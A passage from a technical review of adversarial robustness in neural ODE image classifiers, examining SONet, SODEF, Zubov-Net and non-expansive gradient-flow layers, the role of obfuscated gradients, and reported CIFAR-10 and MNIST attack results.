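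In their slides, Huang and colleagues argue that these changes confound the gradients that PGD relies on, and that the effect weakens as the tolerance tightens. The measurements don't show a clear decline. The end of the first step moves less at tighter tolerances, by 0.018, 0.006 and 0.003. The end of the second step moves by 0.038 at a tolerance of 0.01 and by 0.014 at 0.001, but at the tightest tolerance the attack also causes an extra step.

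A small example shows how a changing step size can mislead an attacker. Suppose we solve dx/dt = x with two Euler steps, of sizes h and 1 − h. From a starting value x, the output is x(1 + h)(2 − h). At x = 1 and h = 0.262, this is 2.193. If the attacker treats h as fixed, the gradient is also 2.193, so raising x to 1.01 should raise the output to 2.215. But if the solver responds by shortening the first step by 0.05, the output falls to 2.189. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would move x in the wrong direction here.

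The output can also jump when err crosses 1. The solver accepts a step if err is exactly 1, but if err is slightly higher, it rejects the step and tries again with one about 10% shorter. In the example, this changes the output from 2.193 to 2.180, however small the change in the input. A gradient computed on either side does not reflect the jump.

These effects may not be large enough to explain the results. In the example, the sign changes only because h responds strongly to x. Over the whole attack on ODENet at a tolerance of 0.1, the first step shortened by just 0.018. The same shift in the example would change the output by 0.4%, and dopri5 is much less sensitive to its step size than Euler's method. If the attacker uses the adjoint method, a loose tolerance adds another source of error.

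### What the solver experiment can't separate

Replacing dopri5 with Euler's method removes the stability as well as the adaptive steps. The blocks of the fixed-step networks cover the interval from 0 to 1 in a single step. With a single Euler step, the undamped block is an ordinary residual block, so the 0% may be the usual result for a naturally trained ResNet. This step also widens the gap between two rotating states, more than threefold at a speed of ω = 3.

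RK4 makes a better comparison. For a linear rotation at speed ω, one step of size 1 multiplies the length by

√(1 − ω⁶/72 + ω⁸/576)

This factor is 0.99 at ω = 1, exceeds 1 only once ω reaches about 2.8, and is 7.6 at ω = 4. If the trained weights make the state rotate slowly, RK4 keeps the block nearly as stable as the exact equation. The RK4 network's score of 0% would then support Huang and colleagues' explanation.

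The recorded steps also support them. At a tolerance of 0.1, dopri5 took only two steps in ODENet, and the second covered about three quarters of the interval. Accuracy rose from 0% with a single RK4 step to 43% with dopri5, but it seems unlikely that such coarse steps caused this gain by following the stable equation more closely.

Two further experiments would give a clearer answer. The first is to solve the block with many small fixed steps, which would keep the dynamics stable without step selection. The second is to record the steps that dopri5 chooses for the clean image and hold them constant during the attack.

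In a test similar to the first, Chu and colleagues trained eleven 56-layer ResNets with step sizes from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰ and found no clear robustness at any step size. But they kept the number of layers the same, so a smaller step also meant a shorter total integration time, and they took their adversarial images from a different network.

The results at tight tolerances are harder to reconcile with the explanation. If the robustness comes from solver error, a much more accurate solver should remove most of it. For SOBlock with dopri5, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers accuracy under PGD-1000 from 63.20% to 46.20%. Nearly all of that drop occurs between 0.1 and 0.01, and going from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. With Bosh3, accuracy is higher at 0.001 than at 0.1, and it peaks at 59.74% between those two tolerances.

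Huang and colleagues suggest that a very loose tolerance harms training with the less accurate solvers and so lowers robust accuracy too. But the Bosh3 network's natural accuracy was slightly higher at a tolerance of 0.1 than at 0.001.

Under PGD-1000 with a solver tolerance of 0.1, ODENet keeps 13.14% accuracy and SOBlock keeps 63.20%. The adaptive-step solver can't explain this 50-point difference, because both networks use the same one. Either the skew-symmetric block makes the gradients more misleading, or it provides some real resistance. The CW and SPSA results make real resistance at this budget unlikely, although Huang and colleagues ran those attacks on the ten-layer networks and not on the larger ones.

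### The choice of loss

CW is a gradient attack that differentiates through the same adaptive-step solver as PGD, but it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, so the solver can't make every gradient useless. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to CW's loss function, whose gradients they describe as more robust.

PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the softmax probabilities. If the correct class leads every other class by 20 points in the raw scores, each wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the gradient is similarly small. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient still works if it is accurate. But when the true gradient is this small, rounding and solver errors can easily determine the sign.

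CW and the version of SPSA that Huang and colleagues ran avoid this problem by using the raw scores. Both successful attacks therefore differ from PGD in their loss, and SPSA also differs in not using gradients. Running PGD with CW's loss would have shown how much each difference matters.

The loss can't be the whole explanation either, because PGD with cross-entropy worked perfectly on the fixed-step networks. PGD may fail only when the network is confident and the solver uses adaptive steps.

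Whatever the reason for PGD's failure, the networks aren't robust, because CW and SPSA found adversarial inputs within the budget for most images. The paper's title is suitably cautious in saying that the robustness "might be" from obfuscated gradients. The abstract goes further and attributes it mainly to adaptive step sizes. The solver experiment makes that explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

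### What the failure means for the stability theory

The attacks did not test the stability theorem directly, because the networks lacked the damping it requires. Huang and colleagues' slides also show a group normalisation step inside each feature block, which the theorem's equations leave out. Group normalisation divides the features by their spread, so it can enlarge a perturbation when the features vary little.

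For the same reasons, the skew-symmetric network's early success under PGD was not good evidence for the theorem. An unstable network with misleading gradients could have produced a similar result, as ODENet's 43% under PGD-20 suggests.

The modest gains that Yan and colleagues reported with a fixed-step solver need another explanation. The numerical method can affect measured robustness even when it does not adapt its steps to the input. On MNIST, Gusak and colleagues also found that robustness differed between fixed-step versions of RK4 that vary only in where they evaluate f and how they weight the results.

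### Later evidence from other groups

In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023), Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues tested one part of Huang and colleagues' explanation. They built an adaptive-step solver that can only keep its step size or change it by a fixed factor. Then they searched for small perturbations that would alter the sequence of steps, whether or not the predicted label changed. For a naturally trained network on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of the images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and on practically all of them with a budget of 0.15.

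Small perturbations can therefore easily change the solver's steps, but this doesn't necessarily affect the classification. An adversarially trained network was just as vulnerable to the attack on its steps, which succeeded 99.3% of the time, but it still classified 95.4% of the images correctly under an ordinary attack with the same budget.

Zeqiri and colleagues also measured the robust accuracy of naturally trained neural ODEs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it was 0.1% at a budget of 0.1. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.8% on clean images to 23.2% at a budget of 0.1 and 0.3% at 0.2. Chu and colleagues had reported 93.62% under PGD at 0.2. The two groups used different architectures and integration times, but the gap is large enough to show that a high score in one neural ODE experiment is weak evidence about neural ODEs in general.

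The solver may partly explain the gap. With Zeqiri and colleagues' restricted solver, most tiny changes to the input leave the steps unchanged, so a gradient that treats the steps as fixed is usually correct. With an ordinary adaptive-step solver, the steps shift continuously as the input changes. If Huang and colleagues are right about the cause, attacks should work better on the restricted solver, as they did here. But nobody compared the two solvers in otherwise identical networks in these experiments.

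PGD may also be too weak when its gradients are accurate. *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* (2022) describes an attack that solves a second differential equation alongside the one for the hidden state. The second equation tracks how a small perturbation evolves, and the attack uses the solution to look for a perturbation that changes the label. On most models trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, this attack succeeded considerably more often than PGD, the strongest of the standard attacks on those models.

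A stronger evaluation can also overturn results from AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine defences that run an iterative computation for each input, and found that earlier evaluations had overestimated the robustness of all nine. One of them, SODEF, adds a neural ODE layer to a feature extractor. Its designers had reported that adding this layer to an extractor trained with TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 53.69% to 57.76%.

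SODEF's designers had included a transfer attack, in which the attacker creates adversarial images for one network and tries them on another. They ran AutoAttack on the original TRADES network and gave the resulting images to SODEF. But when AutoAttack fails to fool a network, it returns the clean image by default. The TRADES network resisted the attack on more than half of the images, so many of the supposedly adversarial images given to SODEF had no perturbation.

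Croce and colleagues instead ran an automatic form of PGD on the TRADES network for every image, with several loss functions, and kept the most damaging perturbation even if it hadn't fooled that network. This attack didn't need a gradient through the ODE solver. On 1,000 test images, it reduced SODEF's accuracy to 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the TRADES network alone under AutoAttack. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the figures were 58.2% and 59.1%. The ODE layer doubled the computation per image without adding robustness.

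## Does pulling perturbed inputs towards stable equilibria work better?

SONet is meant to stop the gap between two inputs from growing, while another group of defences is meant to remove it. These defences train the ODE block so that the features of clean images lie at or near stable equilibria, which are states where the motion stops and to which nearby states return. If an attacker shifts the features slightly, the motion should carry them back before the final layer uses them.

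The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. The region of attraction of 1 contains all positive numbers, and that of −1 all negative numbers. By T = 5, solutions starting at 0.5 and 0.6 are both within 0.0001 of 1, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.00003. Solutions starting at 0.05 and −0.05 are also 0.1 apart at first, but they end near 0.99 and −0.99, so the gap grows about twentyfold.

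Suppose the classifier uses the sign of x(T) as the label. No solution crosses 0, so x(T) has the same sign as x(0), and every input gets the label it would have had without the ODE block. The pull makes the outputs look more decisive but doesn't make the classifier more robust. It also shrinks the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which at x(0) = 0.5 is about 0.0004 for T = 5 and 0.00000002 for T = 10. A gradient-based attack may therefore fail at this input, even though moving x(0) to −0.1 would change the label.

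In higher dimensions, a defence of this kind can help because training can bend the boundary between the regions of attraction. The benefit depends on where that boundary lies, not on how strongly the equilibria attract inputs.

### How SODEF creates stable equilibria

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the best-known version, SODEF. They start from a weakness in TisODE, which penalises movement of the state. An ODE block with f = 0 never moves and incurs no penalty, yet it passes every perturbation on unchanged. SODEF therefore also constrains the Jacobian J of f. At the features z(0) of a training image, Kang and colleagues want three things:

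- The speed ‖f(z(0))‖ is small, so the features are close to an equilibrium.
- Every diagonal entry Jᵢᵢ is negative.
- Every diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, so |Jᵢᵢ| is larger than the sum of |Jᵢⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

The two conditions on J ensure that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, by the Levy–Desplanques theorem. For example, the matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (−2, −4) meets both conditions, and its eigenvalues have real part −3.5. Constraining the entries takes much less computation than finding the eigenvalues of a large matrix at every training step.

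The eigenvalue argument is sounder here than in SONet's proof because Kang and colleagues apply it at an equilibrium, where the Jacobian is constant. Close enough to that point, the system behaves like a linear one.

The condition on the rows also prevents small perturbations from growing temporarily, which the condition on the eigenvalues alone does not. Let u be a small gap between two solutions, and let uᵢ be its largest coordinate in absolute value. The size of that coordinate changes at a rate of at most (Jᵢᵢ + Σ|Jᵢⱼ|)·|uᵢ|, which is negative, so the ℓ∞ length of the gap starts shrinking at once. In the example, it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t).

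Training encourages these conditions but does not guarantee them. Kang and colleagues' penalties sum over all the rows of the Jacobian, so a row that meets the conditions can offset one that violates them. For example, a Jacobian with diagonal entries −10 and 1 and zeros elsewhere incurs almost no penalty on its entries, although gaps grow in the second direction. This may not matter much in practice. All the eigenvalues that Kang and colleagues plotted for a trained SODEF had negative real parts, whereas many of those for an unconstrained neural ODE did not.

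A more basic difficulty is that the penalty on speed works against the pull. Kang and colleagues prove that a function f can meet all the conditions on average, using f(z) = −β(z − c) around one centre c per class, with β small enough to keep the speed below any chosen limit. With β = 0.01 and T = 5, such a block removes only 5% of a perturbation. The theorem shows that the conditions are compatible, but not that they produce a useful pull.

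### The fixed final layer

Kang and colleagues fix SODEF's final layer before training. It has one unit vector per class, and they make the largest cosine similarity between any two vectors as small as possible to keep the equilibria of different classes from lying close together. For L classes, the smallest achievable maximum is 1/(1 − L). Two vectors then point in opposite directions, three stand 120 degrees apart, and ten stand about 96 degrees apart.

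Fixing the layer also keeps large weights from undoing the block's shrinking, as the final weight of 9 did in the earlier one-dimensional example. With ten classes, the difference between any two class vectors always has length 1.49. However, the feature extractor can still enlarge the features.

Kang and colleagues' ablation experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much this layer matters. All five networks in the table use a ResNet-18 feature extractor, and the attack is 20-step PGD with ε = 0.1. The stable block follows dz/dt = −CCᵀz, where C is a trained matrix.

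| ODE block | Final layer | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trained | 2.6 |
| None | Fixed | 20.5 |
| Stable | Trained | 5.6 |
| Stable | Fixed | 29.2 |
| Unconstrained linear | Fixed | 18.8 |

Adding the stable block alone gains 3 points, and holding the final layer fixed alone gains about 18. Together they gain almost 27, so the stable block contributes, but mainly when the final layer can't adapt to it. This block pulls every image towards the same equilibrium, the origin, so its contribution can't come from returning each image to an equilibrium of its own class.

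### SODEF's reported robustness

In the main experiments, Kang and colleagues used pretrained feature extractors. They trained for 30 epochs with the ODE block frozen, then for 120 epochs with the stability penalties. They solved the ODE with a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method, usually up to T = 5. Only one experiment used an adversarially trained extractor, which came from a TRADES network and stayed frozen.

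| Data | Extractor's training | Attack and budget | No ODE block (%) | SODEF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Natural | PGD, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0.31 | 45.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | PGD, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 3.09 | 55.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | Natural | PGD, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 2.39 | 22.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | Natural | AutoAttack, ℓ2, 0.5 (T = 10) | 0.00 | 79.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.69 | 57.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | AutoAttack, ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.42 | 67.75 |

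The CIFAR budget of 0.1 for PGD seems to apply to normalised pixel values, which would make it only about 0.02, or 5/255, on the usual scale. The attack was also crude, because its step size of 0.1 was as large as the whole budget, so PGD could not make fine adjustments.

The most striking result, 79.10% accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training, depends heavily on the integration time T. On CIFAR-10, with the same kind of attack, accuracy was 3.34% at T = 5, 4.52% at T = 6, 24.22% at T = 7 and 80.16% at T = 8. Kang and colleagues explain that longer integration gives the block more time to remove the perturbation. But longer integration also shrinks the gradient, as in the one-dimensional example, and the results of AutoAttack's individual attacks suggest this happened here.

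FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, fooled the CIFAR-10 network on no images from T = 5 onwards, yet at T = 5 the other attacks together found adversarial inputs for nearly every image. At T = 5, PGD left less than 10% accuracy, while Square, the random search without gradients, left 80.30%. At T = 10, Square was the stronger attack, leaving 85.55% while the two forms of PGD left about 92%. When a gradient-free attack overtakes gradient-based ones, obfuscated gradients are a likely reason. A simple check would be to test the T = 10 network on adversarial images made on the T = 5 network.

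Kang and colleagues' transfer tests give mixed results. PGD images made on a plain ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network in the table to 34%, while attacking the network directly left 55.59%. They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients could explain this. In a second test, on the simpler linear block, the direct attack was stronger, leaving 29.2% accuracy compared with 43.9% and 51.3% for two transfer attacks. They conclude that the ODE block doesn't obfuscate gradients, but the second test supports this only for the linear block.

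The choice of solver doesn't seem to be the cause. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, SODEF scored about 70% with three fixed-step solvers, including Euler's method, and 68% with the fifth-order one. SOBlock lost all its accuracy under PGD when it used a fixed-step solver. The contraction is a more plausible source of weak gradients in SODEF, though FGSM is too weak an attack for these results to be conclusive.

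### What outside evaluations left of the gain

SODEF's gain on top of TRADES disappeared when Croce and colleagues used a stronger transfer attack. On the same 1,000 images, SODEF scored 60.9% against the kind of AutoAttack transfer its designers had used, 8.7 points more than against the new attack.

The original results already contained a warning. Against the TRADES network without SODEF, the gradient-free Square attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks, leaving 59.12% accuracy. With SODEF added, Square was the strongest, leaving 62.21%, while PGD with cross-entropy loss left 70.90%.

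RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial defences, lists a larger SODEF model for CIFAR-10. This model adds the ODE block to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16.

| Model | Natural (%) | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | Best known robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23 | 66.58 | 66.56 |
| The same with SODEF | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

The drop from 71.28% to 64.20% comes from adding the same kind of transfer attack, this time from the original WideResNet. The leaderboard marks SODEF's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable. The ODE block raises natural accuracy by 1.5 points but, under the stronger evaluation, lowers robust accuracy by 2.4 points. For comparison, a naturally trained network on the same leaderboard has 0% robust accuracy.

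### Why a stable equilibrium may not protect the label

One objection is that a perturbed image may have its own equilibrium. Kang and colleagues prove a version of this themselves. If the features of natural images fill an open region of the feature space, no continuous f can make all of them stable equilibria. It would have to be zero throughout the region, so its Jacobian would be zero there too, and nothing would pull a perturbed state back. The missing pull is harmless if the perturbed features still get the right label, but an attacker will look for perturbations that change the label.

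To address this, SODEF is designed to have at least one stable equilibrium per class and only slow movement elsewhere. But slow movement may leave most of the perturbation in place, as in the example with β = 0.01. Luo and colleagues object to tying each clean image to its own equilibrium because they think a perturbed image only has to reach the region of the correct class, not return to its original features.

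A small change in the pixels may also cause the feature extractor to produce features outside the region of attraction. Kang and colleagues tested the ODE block separately by perturbing the features directly, using FGSM with a budget of 0.5. SODEF kept 59.9% accuracy, an unconstrained neural ODE kept 18.5%, and the network without an ODE block fell to zero. SODEF's ODE block can therefore resist changes to its own input, at least under a single-step attack.

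Training the extractor together with the block helps somewhat. On CIFAR-100, SODEF scored 22.35% under PGD with a fine-tuned extractor and 17.32% with a frozen one. An adversarially trained extractor keeps the features closer to their original values, but the ODE block showed no benefit with such an extractor in the outside evaluations.

Stability also doesn't separate the classes. If all inputs flow to the same equilibrium, a perturbed cat ends up close to the original cat, but so does a dog. Luo and colleagues credit this objection to *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which three of SODEF's four designers co-wrote. That paper proposes Hamiltonian dynamics for graph neural networks, with a learned energy function that determines where states settle. SODEF addresses the problem with its fixed final layer, which pushes the classes apart but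 doesn't determine the boundaries between regions of attraction.

### Other stability conditions

Several methods also use a stable target but impose a different condition. Luo and colleagues summarise them and include LyaNet and FxTS-Net in their experiments.

LyaNet (Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) builds a Lyapunov condition into the training loss. The condition requires exponential stability, meaning that the distance to the target shrinks at a guaranteed exponential rate. Exponential decay never fully reaches the target, but the classifier has to use the state at a finite time T. FxTS-Net (Luo and colleagues) therefore requires the state to converge within a time that the designer sets. ASODE (Li, Xin and Liu, 2022) extends SODEF's approach to equations in which f changes with time. FI-ODE, a related method designed for proving robustness, keeps states inside a region chosen in advance.

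Luo and colleagues argue that such methods impose stability on regions that don't match the classifier's decisions, so a state can be inside a stable region and still get the wrong label. To fix this, they propose Zubov-Net, in which the functions that define the stable regions also determine the label.

### How Zubov-Net matches stability to the label

Zubov-Net gives each class i an equilibrium cᵢ and a learned function Vᵢ, which is zero at cᵢ and positive everywhere else. Vᵢ is convex, so it has no other low points. The network rescales it to

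Wᵢ = 1 − exp(−Vᵢ)

which rises from 0 at the equilibrium towards 1 far away. At time T, the class with the smallest W wins, and the probabilities are roughly proportional to 1/Wᵢ. If three classes have W values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, their probabilities are about 81%, 10% and 9%.

To make W describe the actual motion, Luo and colleagues use Zubov's theorem. It states that the region of attraction is exactly the set where W < 1 if W approaches 1 at the region's boundary and changes along every solution at the rate

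dW/dt = −Φ·(1 − W)

where Φ is a function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. (The theorem also requires W to stay above zero away from the equilibrium.)

For example, the equation dx/dt = −x + x³ has a stable equilibrium at 0, and its region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1. If W = x², the chain rule gives dW/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²). This is Zubov's equation with Φ = 2x², and W < 1 holds exactly on that interval. The guess W = x²/4, which would extend the region to ±2, is wrong because at x = 1.5 this W rises at a rate of 1.4, while Zubov's equation requires it to fall.

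Zubov-Net's consistency loss is the squared error in this equation:

(∇Wᵢ · f + Φᵢ·(1 − Wᵢ))²

Training adjusts both the motion and the functions Wᵢ to reduce the error. The algorithm checks points along each training image's path and uses projected gradient steps to search for hidden states with a large error. This search is adversarial, but it perturbs hidden states rather than images.

The separation loss deals with the objection that stability doesn't keep classes apart. The algorithm samples points on the boundary of one class's region and trains the functions W of all other classes to be large there, which pushes the regions apart. A third loss trains the Lyapunov classifier to give the correct label.

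Luo and colleagues prove that if the consistency loss is exactly zero, the regions don't overlap and each correctly classified image has a certified radius

ε* = (1 − W(z(0))) / (K₁ · K_W)

Here W belongs to the correct class, and K₁ and K_W are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and W. If W(z(0)) = 0.1, K₁ = 100 and K_W = 1, the radius is 0.009. A sensitive extractor therefore weakens this guarantee too.

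As defined, though, the consistency loss can't reach zero when there are two or more classes. In the one-dimensional example, W = x² corresponds to V = −ln(1 − x²), which becomes infinite at the boundary. Zubov-Net's V is finite everywhere, so W is always below 1 and each class's region covers the whole space. Zero loss would therefore require every state to converge to several different equilibria, which is impossible. The sampling algorithm can avoid this problem in practice by placing the boundary at a chosen level below 1, but the proofs don't automatically apply in that case. Luo and colleagues leave the case of an approximately minimised consistency loss to future work.

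### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Luo and colleagues tested Zubov-Net and other stabilised networks in the comparison where ResNet-18 and the unconstrained neural ODE nearly tied, using the same ResNet-18 feature extractor. They solved the ODEs up to T = 1 with dopri5, at a tolerance of 0.1 in training and 0.001 in validation. They attacked the networks with FGSM and four ten-step iterative methods, including PGD, at ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Against Zubov-Net, the attacker could differentiate through the whole network, including the Lyapunov classifier. The "attacked" columns average the ten results for each naturally trained model.

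| Model | CIFAR-10 natural (%) | CIFAR-10 attacked (%) | Tiny-ImageNet natural (%) | Tiny-ImageNet attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.11 | 40.26 | 51.37 | 10.38 |
| SODEF | 90.19 | 47.14 | 52.95 | 11.13 |
| LyaNet | 88.34 | 50.19 | 49.35 | 13.38 |
| FxTS-Net | 88.52 | 50.95 | 49.44 | 13.86 |
| Zubov-Net | 91.29 | 57.12 | 53.65 | 13.91 |

On CIFAR-10, Zubov-Net leads the next-best model by 6 points without losing natural accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it leads FxTS-Net by 0.05 points, although its natural accuracy is 4 points higher. Luo and colleagues suggest that keeping the regions apart becomes harder with more classes.

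The attacks show the same weaknesses against Zubov-Net as against the plain ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, doubling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy under PGD only from 59.94% to 59.37%. Single-step FGSM was the stronger attack at both budgets and reduced accuracy to 56.83% at the smaller one.

Luo and colleagues also ran stronger tests on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255. The gradient-free Square attack reduced Zubov-Net's accuracy to 24.91%, and a transfer attack from separately trained networks reduced it to 23.11%. AutoAttack reduced it to 6.84%, compared with 4.32% for LyaNet. PGD had therefore failed to find adversarial inputs for about half of the test images. Zubov-Net still outperforms the other stabilised networks in these tests, but very little of its apparent robustness remains.

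Luo and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a strong adaptive attack, but it is a fixed package that isn't tailored to the defence. The gradient of W contains the factor exp(−V), which is only about 0.00005 when V = 10. The separation loss makes V large for the wrong classes, so the part of the gradient that points towards a wrong class can almost vanish. A tailored attack could avoid this problem by lowering that class's V directly instead of working with W.

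### A stronger pull or a different classifier?

An ablation experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that most of Zubov-Net's measured gain over a plain neural ODE comes from its Lyapunov classifier rather than its two stability losses (consistency and separation). Luo and colleagues averaged accuracy over five kinds of image corruption and five attacks at 8/255. Zubov-Net scored 67.05%, and a version trained only with classification losses scored 64.53%. The plain neural ODE's average, calculated from their other results, is 58.2%. So replacing the linear classifier with the Lyapunov classifier gained about 6 points, and adding the stability losses gained another 2.5.

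Luo and colleagues also tested a stronger pull towards the equilibrium. They removed the separation loss and relaxed Zubov's equation to an inequality, which allowed W to fall faster than the equation requires. The average rate of change of W went from −0.4 to −0.8, but at least in this network, the stronger pull reduced robustness from 65.72% to 64.33% and natural accuracy by about a point.

Adversarial training had a much larger effect than any of the stability conditions. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, three standard adversarially trained networks scored between 12.25% and 25.13% under AutoAttack, whereas naturally trained Zubov-Net scored 6.84%. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES raised its AutoAttack score to 25.81%, with a natural accuracy of 88.81%. The combination beat the best of the three standard networks by 0.7 points under AutoAttack and by 1.9 points (47.24% against 45.33%) under Square.

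## Do non-expansive and contractive dynamics close the gap?

A skew-symmetric layer loses its distance guarantee when the activation's slope differs between coordinates. SODEF and Zubov-Net only encourage stability during training. A different arrangement of the weights gives a real guarantee:

dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b)

The layer multiplies the state by a matrix A, applies the activation σ, and multiplies the result by −Aᵀ. If σ never decreases, as with ReLU and tanh, the one-sided Lipschitz constant ν is at most zero for any weights. Since ν bounds the rate at which solutions separate, the distance between two solutions can't grow.

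### A layer that only moves downhill

The proof takes three lines. Let x and y be two solutions, and write p = Ax + b and q = Ay + b, so that A(x − y) = p − q. Then

½ · d/dt ‖x − y‖² = −(x − y)ᵀAᵀ(σ(p) − σ(q))

= −(p − q)ᵀ(σ(p) − σ(q))

= −Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(σ(pᵢ) − σ(qᵢ)) ≤ 0

Each product in the last sum is zero or positive, because a larger input to σ never gives a smaller output. The sum therefore has the right sign even when the slopes differ between coordinates. With the earlier matrix, whose rows are (0, −4) and (4, 0), and slopes of 1 and 0, gaps could grow at a rate of 2 in a layer of the form σ(Ax + b). In the new layer, the first coordinate of a small gap stays constant and the second shrinks at a rate of 16.

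Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023) build a classifier from such layers in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*. They describe the motion as a gradient flow, in which the state always moves in the direction that decreases some function fastest. That function is the sum of S(pᵢ) over all coordinates, where S is the integral of σ. S is convex (bowl-shaped) because its slope, σ, never decreases. The sum is therefore convex too, and two states that follow the gradient flow of the same convex function never move farther apart.

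Unlike a rotation or a uniform contraction, this layer can treat directions differently. If A has the single row (1, 0), only the first coordinate changes. Training could therefore shrink directions that carry no information about the class, which would increase the ratio of the distance between classes to the size of a perturbation. The guarantee doesn't ensure that training will do this.

### Step sizes that preserve the guarantee

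Euler's method can still make gaps grow if its steps are too long. With L as the largest slope of σ and ‖A‖ as the largest factor by which A stretches a vector, Sherry and colleagues' condition is

h ≤ 2 / (L‖A‖²)

One Euler step multiplies a small difference between two states by the matrix I − h·AᵀDA, where D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes, which lie between 0 and L. The eigenvalues of this matrix lie between 1 − hL‖A‖² and 1, so the difference does not grow if h ≤ 2/(L‖A‖²).

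For ‖A‖ = 2 and L = 1, the step-size limit is 2/4 = 0.5. In the simplest case, dx/dt = −4x, one Euler step of size h multiplies the gap between two trajectories by 1 − 4h. A step of 0.25 removes the gap, and a step of 0.5 reverses it but keeps its length. A step of 0.6 multiplies it by −1.4, so it grows by 40%. No step size is safe for an undamped rotation, because every Euler step lengthens the gap. Sherry and colleagues show that Heun's method and RK4 have the same limit as Euler's method in this layer.

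Training can increase ‖A‖ until a step that was safe at the start becomes too long. Sherry and colleagues remedy this by dividing the block's time interval into more steps, rather than by scaling the weights back down. A block with a total time of 1, ‖A‖ = 3 and L = 1 needs at least 9/2 = 4.5 steps, so it gets five steps of 0.2. Their CIFAR-10 network started with 15 steps in total and used at most 63 during training.

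In this adaptive approach, unlike in an adaptive-step solver, the number of steps depends on the weights and not on the image, so an attacker can't change the steps by changing the input. Differentiating through the steps gives the network's true gradient, which removes the suspected cause of SONet's misleading gradients.

The condition relies on an estimate of ‖A‖, which Sherry and colleagues compute with the power method. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by A and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that A stretches most. They run one iteration after each weight update, starting from the previous result. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a poor estimate could allow a step that is slightly too long.

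### A direct comparison with adversarial training

Sherry and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first is a non-expansive network with three groups of five gradient-flow blocks, convolutions that add channels, and pooling layers that shrink the image. The other two are ordinary ResNets with the same layout but two independent weight matrices per block, which gives each about 497,000 parameters instead of 255,000. They trained one ResNet on unmodified images and the other on adversarial images made with seven steps of PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

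The test attack was PGD with 100 steps, also in ℓ2, over a range of budgets. The third column below averages accuracy over that range. Times are for a batch of 512 images, and the non-expansive network's training time includes 5 ms for the power method.

| Network | Natural (%) | Average under attack (%) | Training step (ms) | Classification (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, natural training | 90.2 | 14.2 | 20 | 6 |
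| Non-expansive, natural training | 84.2 | 23.4 | 25–88 | 6–26 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 90.1 | 30.4 | 163 | 6 |

The non-expansive network closes a little over half of the gap between the two ResNets. Sherry and colleagues point out that its accuracy falls with the budget at almost the same rate as the adversarially trained network's. They attribute nearly all of the remaining difference to the non-expansive network's lower natural accuracy, which they put at 6.9 points lower, although the figures they report are 5.9 points apart.

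Even given their explanation, the stable network still does worse on both measures. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet's natural accuracy by 0.1 points in this experiment, while the constraint lowered it by six. Each training step took at most roughly half as long for the non-expansive network as for adversarial training, but classifying images with the non-expansive network could take four times as long.

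The attack results look more trustworthy than those for SONet. The network has fixed steps, and Sherry and colleagues trained it with a hinge loss, which stops decreasing once the correct class leads by a small margin (here 0.1). Training therefore does little to push the scores so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient used by PGD vanishes. But they didn't run CW or a gradient-free attack, the attacks that exposed SONet's weakness.

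The guarantee covers the gradient-flow blocks. Sherry and colleagues describe no comparable limit on the classifier's final linear layer or the convolutions that add channels, so the network as a whole may still amplify a perturbation.

### Finding the worst combination of slopes

Other methods keep the ordinary layer σ(Ax + b) and adjust A until ν is small enough. This requires calculating ν, which is a maximum over every possible combination of slopes. Guglielmi and colleagues prove that the worst combination normally puts each slope at one end of its range. With 64 coordinates, that leaves 2⁶⁴ combinations, too many to check, so they start from one combination and follow the gradient, moving each slope in the direction that increases ν until the slope reaches an end of its range.

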